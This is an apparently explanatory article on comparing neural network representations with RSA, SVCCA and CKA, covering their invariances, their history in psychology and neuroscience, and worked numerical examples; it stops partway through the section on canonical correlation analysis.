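# Comparing neural networks with representational similarity analysis, SVCCA and CKA

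## The problem of comparing two networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is. Each method compares records of the two networks' activity on the same set of inputs and produces a single score. Psychologists and neuroscientists ask similar questions about people, animals and brains. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use the term "representational alignment" across these fields to mean the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree.

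A researcher can read every number inside an artificial network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but two networks are still hard to compare. Their neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so a researcher cannot compare them by checking whether the first neuron of each responds to the same inputs and then moving on to the next pair. Often the two networks do not even have the same number of neurons.

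### Layers, activations and the activation matrix

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the last layer's outputs are good enough. The initial weights are usually drawn at random, and this random starting point is the seed. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same architecture, training data and training procedure.

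To study a layer, a researcher runs *n* inputs through the network and records the activations of the layer's *p* neurons in a table with *n* rows and *p* columns. For example, 10,000 photographs and a layer of 512 neurons give a 10,000 by 512 table. Researchers call this table the activation matrix, or the layer's representation. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one photograph, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the photographs.

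A full description of a neuron would list its response to every possible input. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) point out in *SVCCA* that nobody could compile such a list or draw conclusions from it, so they use the neuron's responses to a finite set of inputs from the training or validation data. The result of a comparison therefore depends on which inputs are chosen. For example, two layers may look similar on easy photographs but quite different on strange ones.

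A convolutional layer applies the same small set of neurons to every patch of an image, so one image produces a grid of activations rather than a single row of the table. When Raghu and colleagues compare a layer with its counterpart in a network of the same design, they treat each patch as a separate row, because the patches in the two layers correspond. For layers of different kinds, they unroll the grid into one long row per image.

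Both networks must receive the same inputs in the same order. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a representational similarity measure as a rule that assigns a score to two activation matrices computed from identical inputs. Row 17, for example, corresponds to the same photograph in both matrices, but the columns, which correspond to neurons, have no such matching.

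### Why neurons cannot be paired off

Swapping the third and fortieth neurons of a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, because the next layer sums the same weighted terms in a different order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves this in one line, and *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) traces the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. The usual random starting weights favour none of them, so which neuron ends up with which role depends on the seed.

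Larger parts of a network have the same problem, including attention heads, the components of language models that move information from one word to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. Even if two models share architecture and data, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to perform the same function in both.

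If the order of the neurons were the only obstacle, one could search for the reordering that best matches the columns. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tried this on four image classifiers that differed only in random seed and had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The paper also explains why a perfect pairing might not exist. One network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces while another uses five. The sixth neuron would then be paired with one that has almost nothing to do with faces, even though both networks handle faces equally well.

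Reordering columns cannot match neurons one to one between layers of different widths. The layers in that experiment ranged from 96 neurons (counting each scanning neuron once) to 4,096 in the layers just before the output.

A network can also spread information across several neurons. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different seeds to reproduce the same four curves, and plotted the most active neurons in the last hidden layer of each. The two sets of plots look unrelated when compared neuron by neuron. But both networks may hold the same information, mixed differently across their neurons, and a method that only pairs individual neurons would miss it.

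### Rotations and other linear remixings

A layer with two neurons is enough to picture such mixtures. Each input is a point on a plane, with the first neuron's activation as its horizontal coordinate and the second neuron's as its vertical coordinate. Suppose a photograph of a cat is at (4, 0), one of a dog is at (4, 3) and one of a truck is at (0, 0). The cat is then 3 units from the dog and 4 from the truck.

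Rotating all the dots by 37 degrees about the point (0, 0) moves the cat to (3.2, 2.4) and the dog to (1.4, 4.8), and leaves the truck where it is. Both columns of the table change. The first neuron, which used to give the cat and the dog the same value, now gives them different values. The distances stay the same, with the cat still 3 units from the dog and 4 from the truck. Rotations and reflections, alone or in combination, are the orthogonal transformations. They multiply the activation matrix *X* by a square matrix *Q* for which *QᵀQ* is the identity matrix. Swapping the two neurons is also an orthogonal transformation, since it reflects the dots across the diagonal line where both neurons have the same value.

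Stretching the original sheet vertically to four times its height moves the dog to (4, 12). The cat is now 12 units from the dog but still 4 from the truck, so its nearest neighbour has changed. No information is lost, because dividing the second neuron's activations by four restores the original picture. This stretch is an invertible linear transformation, which is any reversible remixing of neurons by multiplication and addition. Such transformations can stretch some directions and shrink others. Orthogonal transformations are the special case that keeps every distance the same.

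The stretch also changes the principal components of the cloud of dots. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, and the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first. Layers with more neurons have more components, defined in the same way and ordered by how much of the variance each carries. A rotation turns the components along with the cloud and leaves their variances unchanged, but a stretch can reorder them. In the example, the first component originally lies closer to the first neuron's axis, and after the stretch it runs almost along the second neuron's.

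Such different pictures can be treated as the same representation because the next layer can compensate for the difference. If that layer multiplies the activations *X* by weights *W*, then replacing *X* with *XA* and *W* with *A*⁻¹*W* gives the same product, since *A* and its inverse cancel. In the stretched example, the next layer only needs to divide the weights applied to the second neuron by four.

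How freely a network's neurons can be remixed without changing its output depends on the layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks without nonlinear functions, where the earlier weights can produce any invertible remixing and the later weights can undo it. A function that zeroes negative values allows less remixing because it acts on each neuron separately. Neurons can still trade places or change scale, but later weights generally can't undo a rotation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes layers with such a function as having a privileged basis, which means that the individual neuron axes are meaningful. It contrasts them with the residual stream of a language model, the running total that the model's layers read from and add to, where no operation singles out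 any axis.

### What a measure should ignore

A similarity measure is invariant to a class of transformations if no transformation in the class changes its score. If *s*(*X*, *Y*) is the score of two activation matrices, invariance to invertible linear transformation means that *s*(*X*, *Y*) equals *s*(*XA*, *YB*) for all invertible matrices *A* and *B*. Invariance to orthogonal transformation is the weaker property that this equality holds whenever *A* and *B* are orthogonal. A measure with this weaker property gives the original sheet and the rotated one a perfect match. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations also gives a perfect match between the original and the stretched sheet, where the cat sits next to the truck.

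A similarity measure has to be invariant to some transformations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states the requirement for language models: if one can rotate the hidden activations and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the model computes exactly the same function, then a number that changes under the rotation depends on the choice of coordinates and cannot be a property of that function. But a measure cannot tell apart two representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores, and sometimes even a rotation matters. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose builders gave each axis a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating those representations would destroy the meanings that make them readable.

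The main dispute is whether a comparison should ignore stretching. Raghu and colleagues want a measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, so that layers with no natural alignment can be compared. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept that the next layer can compensate for such a transformation, but they argue that scale still matters because networks learn directions of large variance sooner than directions of small variance. They add that a measure that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their largest principal components or only in their smallest. They prefer a measure that is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling. A measure that ignored both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons would have to ignore every invertible linear transformation, because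 rotations and such rescalings together generate all of them.

### Which networks, and which layers

Researchers use these measures in three main ways. They compare layers within a network to see where the representation changes and where it stays much the same. They compare the same layer across seeds, where the two tables have equal width but no shared order of columns. And they compare models that differ in architecture, size or training data, where it is also unclear which layers correspond.

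Comparing networks trained from different random seeds gives a baseline for other comparisons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) assume that changing the seed is the smallest possible change to a model, and use it to roughly bound the similarity to expect after larger changes. If two networks trained with the same recipe differ internally, a difference between networks trained with different recipes is hard to interpret without knowing how large the first difference was.

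### Similar outputs and similar insides

Two vision models can process the same picture and both answer "rabbit". Their shared answer does not show how much of the computation leading to it they have in common, a question raised in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*.

Functional similarity is similarity of outputs. It is easier to measure than similarity of internal representations because the columns of the output table have fixed meanings. If column 5 holds the probability of "rabbit" in one network, it does so in the other. The invariances that internal comparisons need would hide real differences between outputs. For example, Klabunde and colleagues observe that a measure that ignores column order would treat a network that assigns all probability to one class as equivalent to a network that assigns it all to another.

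*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two networks with the same outputs but different internals. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture that shows the network's whole behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search. The other was trained by the conventional method to draw exactly the same skull. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so it too can be displayed as a picture, and these pictures differ radically between the two networks.

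Comparing two networks' outputs gives some information about their internal representations. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the disagreement comes entirely from the final classification step. For example, two networks could have identical hidden activity but different final weights. If the outputs agree, we can't infer anything about the earlier layers.

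Two networks can be "the same inside" in several senses. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the function a network computes, the algorithm it uses, the information its representations contain, and the individual components that carry out the computation. For example, two models that sort lists correctly may use different sorting algorithms. RSA, SVCCA and CKA compare activation matrices, so they give the most direct evidence about representations and only indirect evidence about the algorithm or the components.

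### Why the answer matters for understanding AI

Researchers who try to work out how AI systems function usually study one model at a time, and the work is slow. Its value depends heavily on whether the findings hold for other models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studies small groups of connected neurons in image classifiers, uses the term "universality" for the hypothesis that analogous features and connections form across models and tasks. If the strongest form of this hypothesis were true, the paper says, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in once and consult for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

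Comparing networks matters in practice to anyone who wants to check an AI system for safety, because developers often replace their models. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if low-level details differ completely from model to model, it makes little sense for people to map them by hand, and effort is better spent on automated methods that monitor higher-level representations.

Universality also comes in degrees, and a similarity score provides evidence about only some of them. Barez and colleagues distinguish between weak universality, where models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, and strong universality, where the representations themselves converge, as some researchers claim they do. If the strong version is true, detailed findings and the tools built on them could transfer between models with little rework, but if only the weak version is true, even a complete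 account of one model might fail to describe another.

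## How the methods reached machine learning

The published record suggests that machine learning's similarity measures came only partly from neuroscience. Neuroscientists named RSA and were the first to use it widely, but the idea behind it comes from psychology, and a philosopher and a computer scientist applied that idea to artificial networks ten years before RSA had a name. SVCCA builds on a statistical technique from 1936. The formula for CKA comes from research on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are.

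### Similarities between similarities

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman published a study in which people judged how similar the shapes of fifteen US states were, two at a time, sometimes looking at the outlines and sometimes only imagining them. Shepard and Chipman then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that those rated as similar lie close together. The arrangements agreed well from person to person, and it made little difference whether people saw the outlines or imagined them. States with similarly elongated shapes were near each other.

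Shepard and Chipman argued from this that what happens in someone's head when they think of a square need not be square. But it should be more like what happens when they think of a rectangle than what happens when they see a flash of green light. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects, even if no single representation looks like its object.

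The same idea lets researchers compare two minds, or two machines, without matching their parts. They work out how similar the items are to one another within each system, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree.

In 1998 the computer scientist Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on second-order isomorphism. In this theory the visual system represents how similar shapes are to each other and does not need to reconstruct the geometry of each one. That year Edelman and colleagues also applied the idea to brain scanning, in an experiment that *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) reviews. Volunteers looked at computer renderings of animals and vehicles during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Both the activity patterns in one part of the visual cortex and people's own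 similarity judgements reflected divisions between categories.

### A reply to two philosophers

An argument in the philosophy of mind brought the method to artificial networks. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's activation space captures meaning, with similar concepts at nearby points. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named this view "state-space semantics" and attacked it in 1992. They argued that we can't say two people's concepts of a dog occupy similar positions unless we know that both positions are in the same space, which requires the axes of the two spaces to mean the same thing. But the theory was meant to determine whether two things mean the same.

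For neural networks, the problem is that the units of one network have no known match in another. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that representations can be compared without identifying the axes. They accepted that the meaning of a representation depends on its relations to other representations, but argued that these relations can still be compared across systems. On their account, points in two different spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces.

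Researchers could already visualize such relations. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg drew a tree diagram for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Sounds with similar hidden activity shared a branch. The hard "c" was next to "k", and the vowels were apart from the consonants. Researchers could draw such a tree for each of two networks and compare the trees by eye, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to turn that comparison into a number.

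They proposed a simpler procedure, which was a form of RSA, though they didn't use that name. It runs the same *m* inputs through both networks and records the hidden activity. Within each network, it measures the straight-line distance between the activity patterns of every pair of inputs, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. It then correlates the two lists of distances, which have equal length however many neurons each network has. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the activity patterns doesn't change the distances, and the correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so the score has the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues argued for 21 years later.

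Laakso and Cottrell tried the procedure on small networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The 627 samples gave 196,251 pairwise distances per network. Each sample had twelve readings of light intensity across the visible spectrum. They encoded the inputs in four ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave each reading as a decimal between 0 and 1, the "binary" encoding wrote it as eight binary digits, and the "gaussian" encoding turned it into a bump of activity across five input units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, instead of the readings. Because the list was sorted by colour, the number still carried some information about the right answer.

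They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden neurons and its own random starting weights. The correlations between networks were all above 0.87 within each encoding and above 0.8 across the real, binary and gaussian encodings. Correlations between these networks and the ones with sequential inputs were somewhat lower.

Some of the agreement across encodings may come from the inputs. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the four sets of inputs to be quite unlike each other, but when they applied their measure to them, the real and gaussian versions had a correlation of nearly 1. Two networks whose inputs have nearly the same geometry would probably end up alike after learning the same task. The binary networks are better evidence, because their inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the real and gaussian inputs, and training brought the hidden layers closer together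 than the inputs had been.

A second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The others had similar representations regardless of size. Among networks trained on the same encoding, the average correlation was 0.934 for both the real and the sequential encoding. The average correlation between hidden activity and inputs was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Between networks trained on different encodings, the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause.

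They concluded that individuals with different sense organs and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways. The results support the claim about numbers of neurons well. The claim about sense organs holds for three encodings of the same light readings and is doubtful for the fourth. The task may account for part of the agreement. A network that has learned to separate five colours tends to place samples of the same colour close together, so the distances in two such networks will be correlated even if the networks arrange the reds quite differently. A single correlation over all pairs of samples cannot distinguish agreement in how the networks group the colours from agreement in how they arrange the samples within each colour.

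A longer version of the work appeared in the journal *Philosophical Psychology* in 2000, and neuroscientists and machine learning researchers later cited that version.

### RSA in neuroscience

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced RSA under that name in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted neuroscientists to be able to test brain recordings, behavioural measurements and computational models against one another. This is difficult because an fMRI voxel pools the activity of many neurons, an electrode may record a single cell, and a model has its own units. To compare activity patterns directly, a researcher must first decide which model unit corresponds to which voxel or cell. The same problem arises when comparing two people or two species.

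Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead, called representational dissimilarity matrices, or RDMs. The rows and columns of an RDM are the stimuli, such as pictures shown in an experiment. An RDM from a brain region therefore has the same layout as one from a model or from people's similarity judgements, so a researcher can correlate the two entry by entry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that matching the units directly generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

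Neuroscientists had another popular method, decoding, in which they train a classifier on brain activity to see whether it can tell, for example, faces from houses. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that a positive result doesn't show how the categories are arranged. Two categories can be separable when each forms a tight cluster, when all the items sit in one cloud with a boundary through the middle, or when the items within one category are indistinguishable from each other. A classifier might succeed in all three cases, but their RDMs look different.

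A month after the founding paper, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated the method on a large scale. It compared how the two species responded to the same 92 pictures of objects, animals, faces and bodies in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. The analysis used 674 cells recorded one at a time with electrodes in two monkeys. Four people saw the pictures in an fMRI scanner, and the analysis used the 316 voxels in each person that responded most strongly to pictures. Cell-by-cell matching was impossible because, as the paper notes, even two members of one species have different numbers of neurons.

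Across the 4,186 pairs formed by the 92 pictures, the correlation between the monkey and human dissimilarities was 0.49. Kriegeskorte and colleagues shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times and estimated that the probability of getting so high a correlation by chance was less than one in 10,000. In both species the main division was between animate and inanimate things, and faces and bodies formed their own groups among the animate ones. The species agreed least on the pictures of an eggplant and the back of a human head, which were also the only two that the human subjects described as ambiguous.

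Kriegeskorte and colleagues also tested whether shared categories explain the whole correlation, which the work on colour networks had left open, by recomputing it within each category. The correlation was 0.51 among animate things and 0.20 among inanimate ones, so the species agreed on finer distinctions too. It was −0.05 among human faces and 0.12 among animal faces, but with only twelve pictures in each group, neither value was distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that each species represents the faces of its own kind in a special way.

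In the same study, dissimilarities in the human inferior temporal cortex had a correlation of 0.38 with those in the human early visual cortex. The division between animate and inanimate is weak in the early visual cortex, so this agreement probably comes from the shapes of the objects. The correlations of 0.49 between species and 0.38 within the human brain thus have partly different causes, but a reader could not tell this from the correlations alone.

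Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe RSA as rooted in mathematical psychology and cite Shepard and Chipman, Edelman, and Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 article as predecessors. *Introduction to representational similarity analysis*, a set of workshop slides (Kriegeskorte, 2015), again lists that article among the method's sources. These citations show that the founders of RSA counted work on artificial networks among its forerunners, but they do not prove that this work influenced them. The founders may well have reached the idea through psychology alone.

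Researchers also used RSA to test computational models from the beginning. The human-monkey study tested a range of simple and intermediate models of vision, and none reproduced the clustering by category. In 2014 Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte extended this kind of test to deep networks in *Deep supervised, but not unsupervised, models may explain IT cortical representation*, whose title gives the main result. "Supervised" means trained on labelled examples, and "IT" is the inferior temporal cortex. Here neuroscientists borrowed networks from machine learning and used their own method to test them as candidate models of the brain. Researchers have disputed ever since whether a high score makes a network a good model of the brain.

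### Canonical correlation and neuron matching

SVCCA builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936 for two sets of variables measured on the same subjects. CCA finds a weighted sum of each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Like an RDM, CCA doesn't require the two sets to be the same size or their variables to be matched one to one.

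Raghu and colleagues write that nobody had used CCA to compare deep representations before them. They cite a 2004 overview of the technique that David Hardoon and colleagues wrote for machine learning researchers, and they mention two related uses. In language processing, researchers had used CCA in training word representations that cover several languages. In neuroscience, David Sussillo and colleagues (2015) had trained a network to produce the muscle activity of a reaching monkey, and used CCA to compare the network's internal activity with recordings from the monkey's motor cortex.

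This connection to neuroscience is weak. The *SVCCA* paper cites neither RSA papers nor Laakso and Cottrell's work. Raghu and colleagues may have known of RSA, but the citations don't show that they drew on it. Sussillo and colleagues used CCA in their study, but they had taken the technique from statistics.

SVCCA addresses a question that came from within machine learning. Raghu and colleagues cite the neuron-matching study by Li, Yosinski and colleagues as the recent work on comparing several networks, and Jason Yosinski co-wrote both papers. Li and colleagues computed the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other, then looked for the pairing with the highest total correlation. They allowed each neuron only one partner in one version and let several neurons share a partner in another. They also tried mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence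 that also captures nonlinear relations. CCA loosens the matching further by pairing weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons.

SVCCA's other step, reducing each layer to its leading principal components before applying CCA, also had precedents. Kornblith and colleagues trace this combination to a 2003 technical report by Malte Kuss and Thore Graepel and a 2015 paper by Youssef Mroueh and colleagues, neither of which was about comparing networks. Raghu and colleagues instead used it to compare networks, and made the calculation fast enough to compare every layer with every other layer throughout training.

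In a 2018 review, David Barrett, Ari Morcos and Jakob Macke argued openly for borrowing from neuroscience. They observed that both fields are trying to work out how a large population of units solves a problem, and they described techniques from computational neuroscience and deep learning that could help researchers in the other field. In the same year Morcos, with Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio, introduced projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a refinement of SVCCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity. By then at least one researcher was working in both fields, though PWCCA had no direct ancestor in neuroscience.

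### Kernels and the table of similarities

In the CKA paper, Kornblith and colleagues build on earlier comparisons of artificial networks by Laakso and Cottrell, Li and colleagues, and the SVCCA and PWCCA papers. They say that the neuroscience literature on RSA also inspired them, and cite comparisons between brain areas, individuals, species and behaviours, and between brains and artificial networks. They also cite Sussillo and colleagues' study of motor cortex, which the SVCCA paper cites for a different reason.

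Kornblith and colleagues measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each network and then compare the two tables of similarities, rather than relating one network's neurons to the other's. They call this their key insight; Shepard and Chipman had taken the same step in 1970. Kornblith and colleagues note that neuroscientists call such tables representational similarity matrices, and cite the founding RSA paper for the term.

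The formula for CKA came from work on kernels, which are functions that take two inputs and return a number for their similarity. Many machine learning methods of the 1990s and 2000s used the data only through these numbers. In 2005 Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that uses two tables of kernel values to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its size depends on the scale of the data. Normalizing it removes that dependence and gives CKA. Kornblith and colleagues credit the normalized version to papers from 2002 and 2012 on choosing or learning a good kernel for a task.

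Statisticians had also arrived at the simplest version of the formula much earlier. If the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activity patterns (the sum of the products of matching entries), CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier published in 1976. It also equals the congruence coefficient that Ledyard Tucker introduced in 1951 to compare the results of factor analyses, which are widely used in psychological testing. Kornblith and colleagues applied this measure, which many machine learning papers now report, to deep networks 68 years after Tucker introduced it. They argued for its invariances and gave evidence that it works on trained networks.

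RSA reached machine learning from neuroscience, after the idea had passed through psychology and philosophy. It is fair to say that CKA also took one part of its method from neuroscience, the comparison of tables of similarities, although Laakso and Cottrell had already compared such tables in research on artificial networks. SVCCA owes little to neuroscience.

### Noise ceilings and statistical inference

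Machine learning researchers adopted the comparison of tables without most of the statistics that neuroscientists used with it. Brain data come from a few subjects, a limited set of stimuli and noisy instruments, so a correlation between two RDMs is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much it could vary. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe randomization and the bootstrap as the standard tools. Randomization shuffles the stimulus labels many times to estimate what correlations would arise by chance. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, to simulate running the experiment again.

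Kriegeskorte and colleagues used two methods to test how sharply the brain divides animate from inanimate things. They shuffled the labels to test whether the 92 pictures evoked different responses at all, and resampled the pictures to test whether the division would hold for other pictures from the same categories, although still in the same four people. Generalizing to new pictures and new people at once requires resampling both. For this two-factor bootstrap, Neuromatch's teaching page *Representational Similarity Analysis (RSA)* refers readers to a 2023 paper by Heiko Schütt and colleagues.

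Neuroscientists also estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score that a perfect model could be expected to reach on a given set of data. They correlate each person's RDM with the average RDM of the whole group, since no single model can be expected to do better than that average. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower, more cautious estimate. A ceiling would help in judging the human-monkey correlation of 0.49, because noise in the scans and recordings would keep the score below 1 even if the two species represented the pictures identically. Kriegeskorte and colleagues acknowledge that using 92 pictures made their estimate for each one noisier than it would have been with fewer.

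These procedures are available as free software. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) released a toolbox for Matlab, a commercial numerical computing system. The Kriegeskorte Lab lists a successor, rsatoolbox, among its 2025 publications. It is for Python, the main programming language of machine learning, and adds newer distance measures and inference methods. Its developers intend it for testing neural network models as well as analysing brain data.

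The early machine learning papers did much less to estimate uncertainty. Raghu and colleagues plotted one similarity value for each pair of layers, with no margin of error. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds and reported standard errors for some of their comparisons, which is closer to how neuroscientists analyze data from multiple subjects.

Part of the difference is reasonable, because a fixed network produces the same activations every time it runs on the same input, so there is no measurement noise to allow for. But the inputs are still a sample, and networks trained from different seeds vary much as subjects do. The closest equivalent to a noise ceiling is the baseline similarity between networks that differ only in seed.

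Because the fields developed separately, they also use different words for the same things. What neuroscientists call stimuli and similarity matrices, machine learning researchers call examples and kernel matrices. Linear CKA has at least three names. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues wrote *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* partly to address this. They propose a common framework in which researchers specify the systems they compare, the data they present to them, the measurements they take and the rule that turns those measurements into a score. The framework covers the 1998 comparison of colour-sorting networks, the 2008 comparison of monkeys and people, and comparisons of two image classifiers trained from different seeds.

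## How the measures are computed

Every measure starts from two activation matrices, *X* (*n* × *p*₁) and *Y* (*n* × *p*₂). Row *i* of each matrix holds the activations for the same input, and each column holds the activations of one neuron. Most of the measures also need every column to have a mean of zero, so the researcher subtracts each neuron's mean activation over all the inputs. This step, called centering, moves the mean of the rows to the origin and leaves the distances between rows unchanged.

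An example with four inputs and two neurons per network is small enough to work through by hand. The second network's matrix is *Z*.

| Input | Row of *X* | Row of *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| b | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| c | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| d | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

Both matrices are already centered. When plotted, the inputs are the corners of a rectangle, with a at the top right, b at the bottom right, c at the top left and d at the bottom left. The rectangle is 4 wide and 2 high in *X*, and 2 wide and 4 high in *Z*. Halving the first neuron's activations in *X* and doubling the second's gives *Z*, so the two matrices differ by an invertible linear transformation that is not a rotation. Both networks separate left from right and top from bottom, but the larger separation is horizontal in *X* and vertical in *Z*.

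### RSA

RSA begins with an RDM for each network. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the entry for inputs *i* and *j* is

*d*ᵢⱼ = √( Σₖ (*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ)² ),

where *x*ᵢₖ is the activation of neuron *k* on input *i* and the sum runs over all the neurons. The RDM has zeros on its diagonal and is the same above and below it. Only the upper triangle matters, and it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries. The researcher writes the two upper triangles out as lists and correlates them.

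Four inputs give six pairwise distances. The table ranks these distances from smallest to largest, and tied distances share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Distance in *X* | Distance in *Z* | Rank in *X* | Rank in *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| a, c | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| a, d | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| b, c | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| b, d | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
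| c, d | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves. Both lists have a mean of 3.49, so the distances 2, 4 and 4.47 deviate from it by −1.49, 0.51 and 0.98. The products of the paired deviations sum to −1.11. The squared deviations in each list sum to 6.89, so the score is −1.11/6.89, or about −0.16.

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks. The mean rank is 3.5 and the deviations are −2, 0 and 2. The products add up to 8 and the squares to 16, so the score is 0.5, whereas the Pearson correlation is negative. Both networks put the diagonally opposite corners farthest apart, but 4.47 is only slightly more than 4, so this agreement adds little to the Pearson correlation. Ranking spaces the three distances evenly, so the agreement adds more to the Spearman correlation.

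Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation because a researcher usually has no reason to expect the distances in two systems to be proportional. They prefer Kendall's tau-a to Spearman when some of the models predict many equal distances. Tau-a is the number of pairs of entries that both RDMs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, 8 of the 15 pairs agree, 4 disagree and 3 are ties, so tau-a is 4/15, or 0.27. Ties add nothing to the numerator but are included in the total, so even *X* compared with itself gets only 12/15.

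Researchers also choose the distance. Klabunde and colleagues note that RSA's founding paper used Pearson correlation to compare inputs within each system and Spearman correlation to compare the two systems. The dissimilarity of two inputs was 1 minus the correlation of their activity patterns across neurons, which ignores how strong each pattern is overall. Nili and colleagues also list the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance after rescaling the space so that the noise is equal in all directions. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two activity patterns, inside speech models.

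Correlation distance changes the result again in the example. With only two neurons, two patterns correlate at either 1 or −1, so every distance is 0 or 2. In the order of the table, the lists are (0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0) for *X* and (2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2) for *Z*, and both Pearson and Spearman give −0.5. Real layers have hundreds of neurons, and their distances are less extreme. Even so, a score labelled "RSA" is hard to interpret without knowing which distance and correlation were used. The choice of correlation still varies between papers. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses Spearman, and *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses Pearson.

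### CCA

CCA compares weighted sums of neurons instead of distances between inputs. With a list of weights *w* for the neurons of *X* and a list *v* for those of *Y*, the sums are *Xw* and *Yv*, each a list of *n* numbers, one per input. The first canonical correlation is the highest that any choice of weights achieves:

*ρ*₁ = max over *w* and *v* of corr(*Xw*, *Yv*).

The second canonical correlation, *ρ*₂, is the best that a new pair of sums can achieve when each is uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own network. The search continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. If *X* is the smaller layer, there are *p*₁ canonical correlations, and the usual score is their mean:

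CCA(*X*, *Y*) = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … ) / *p*₁.

Some papers average the squares instead, which penalizes weak correlations more.

No trial and error is necessary. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the standard solution, which for centered matrices starts from

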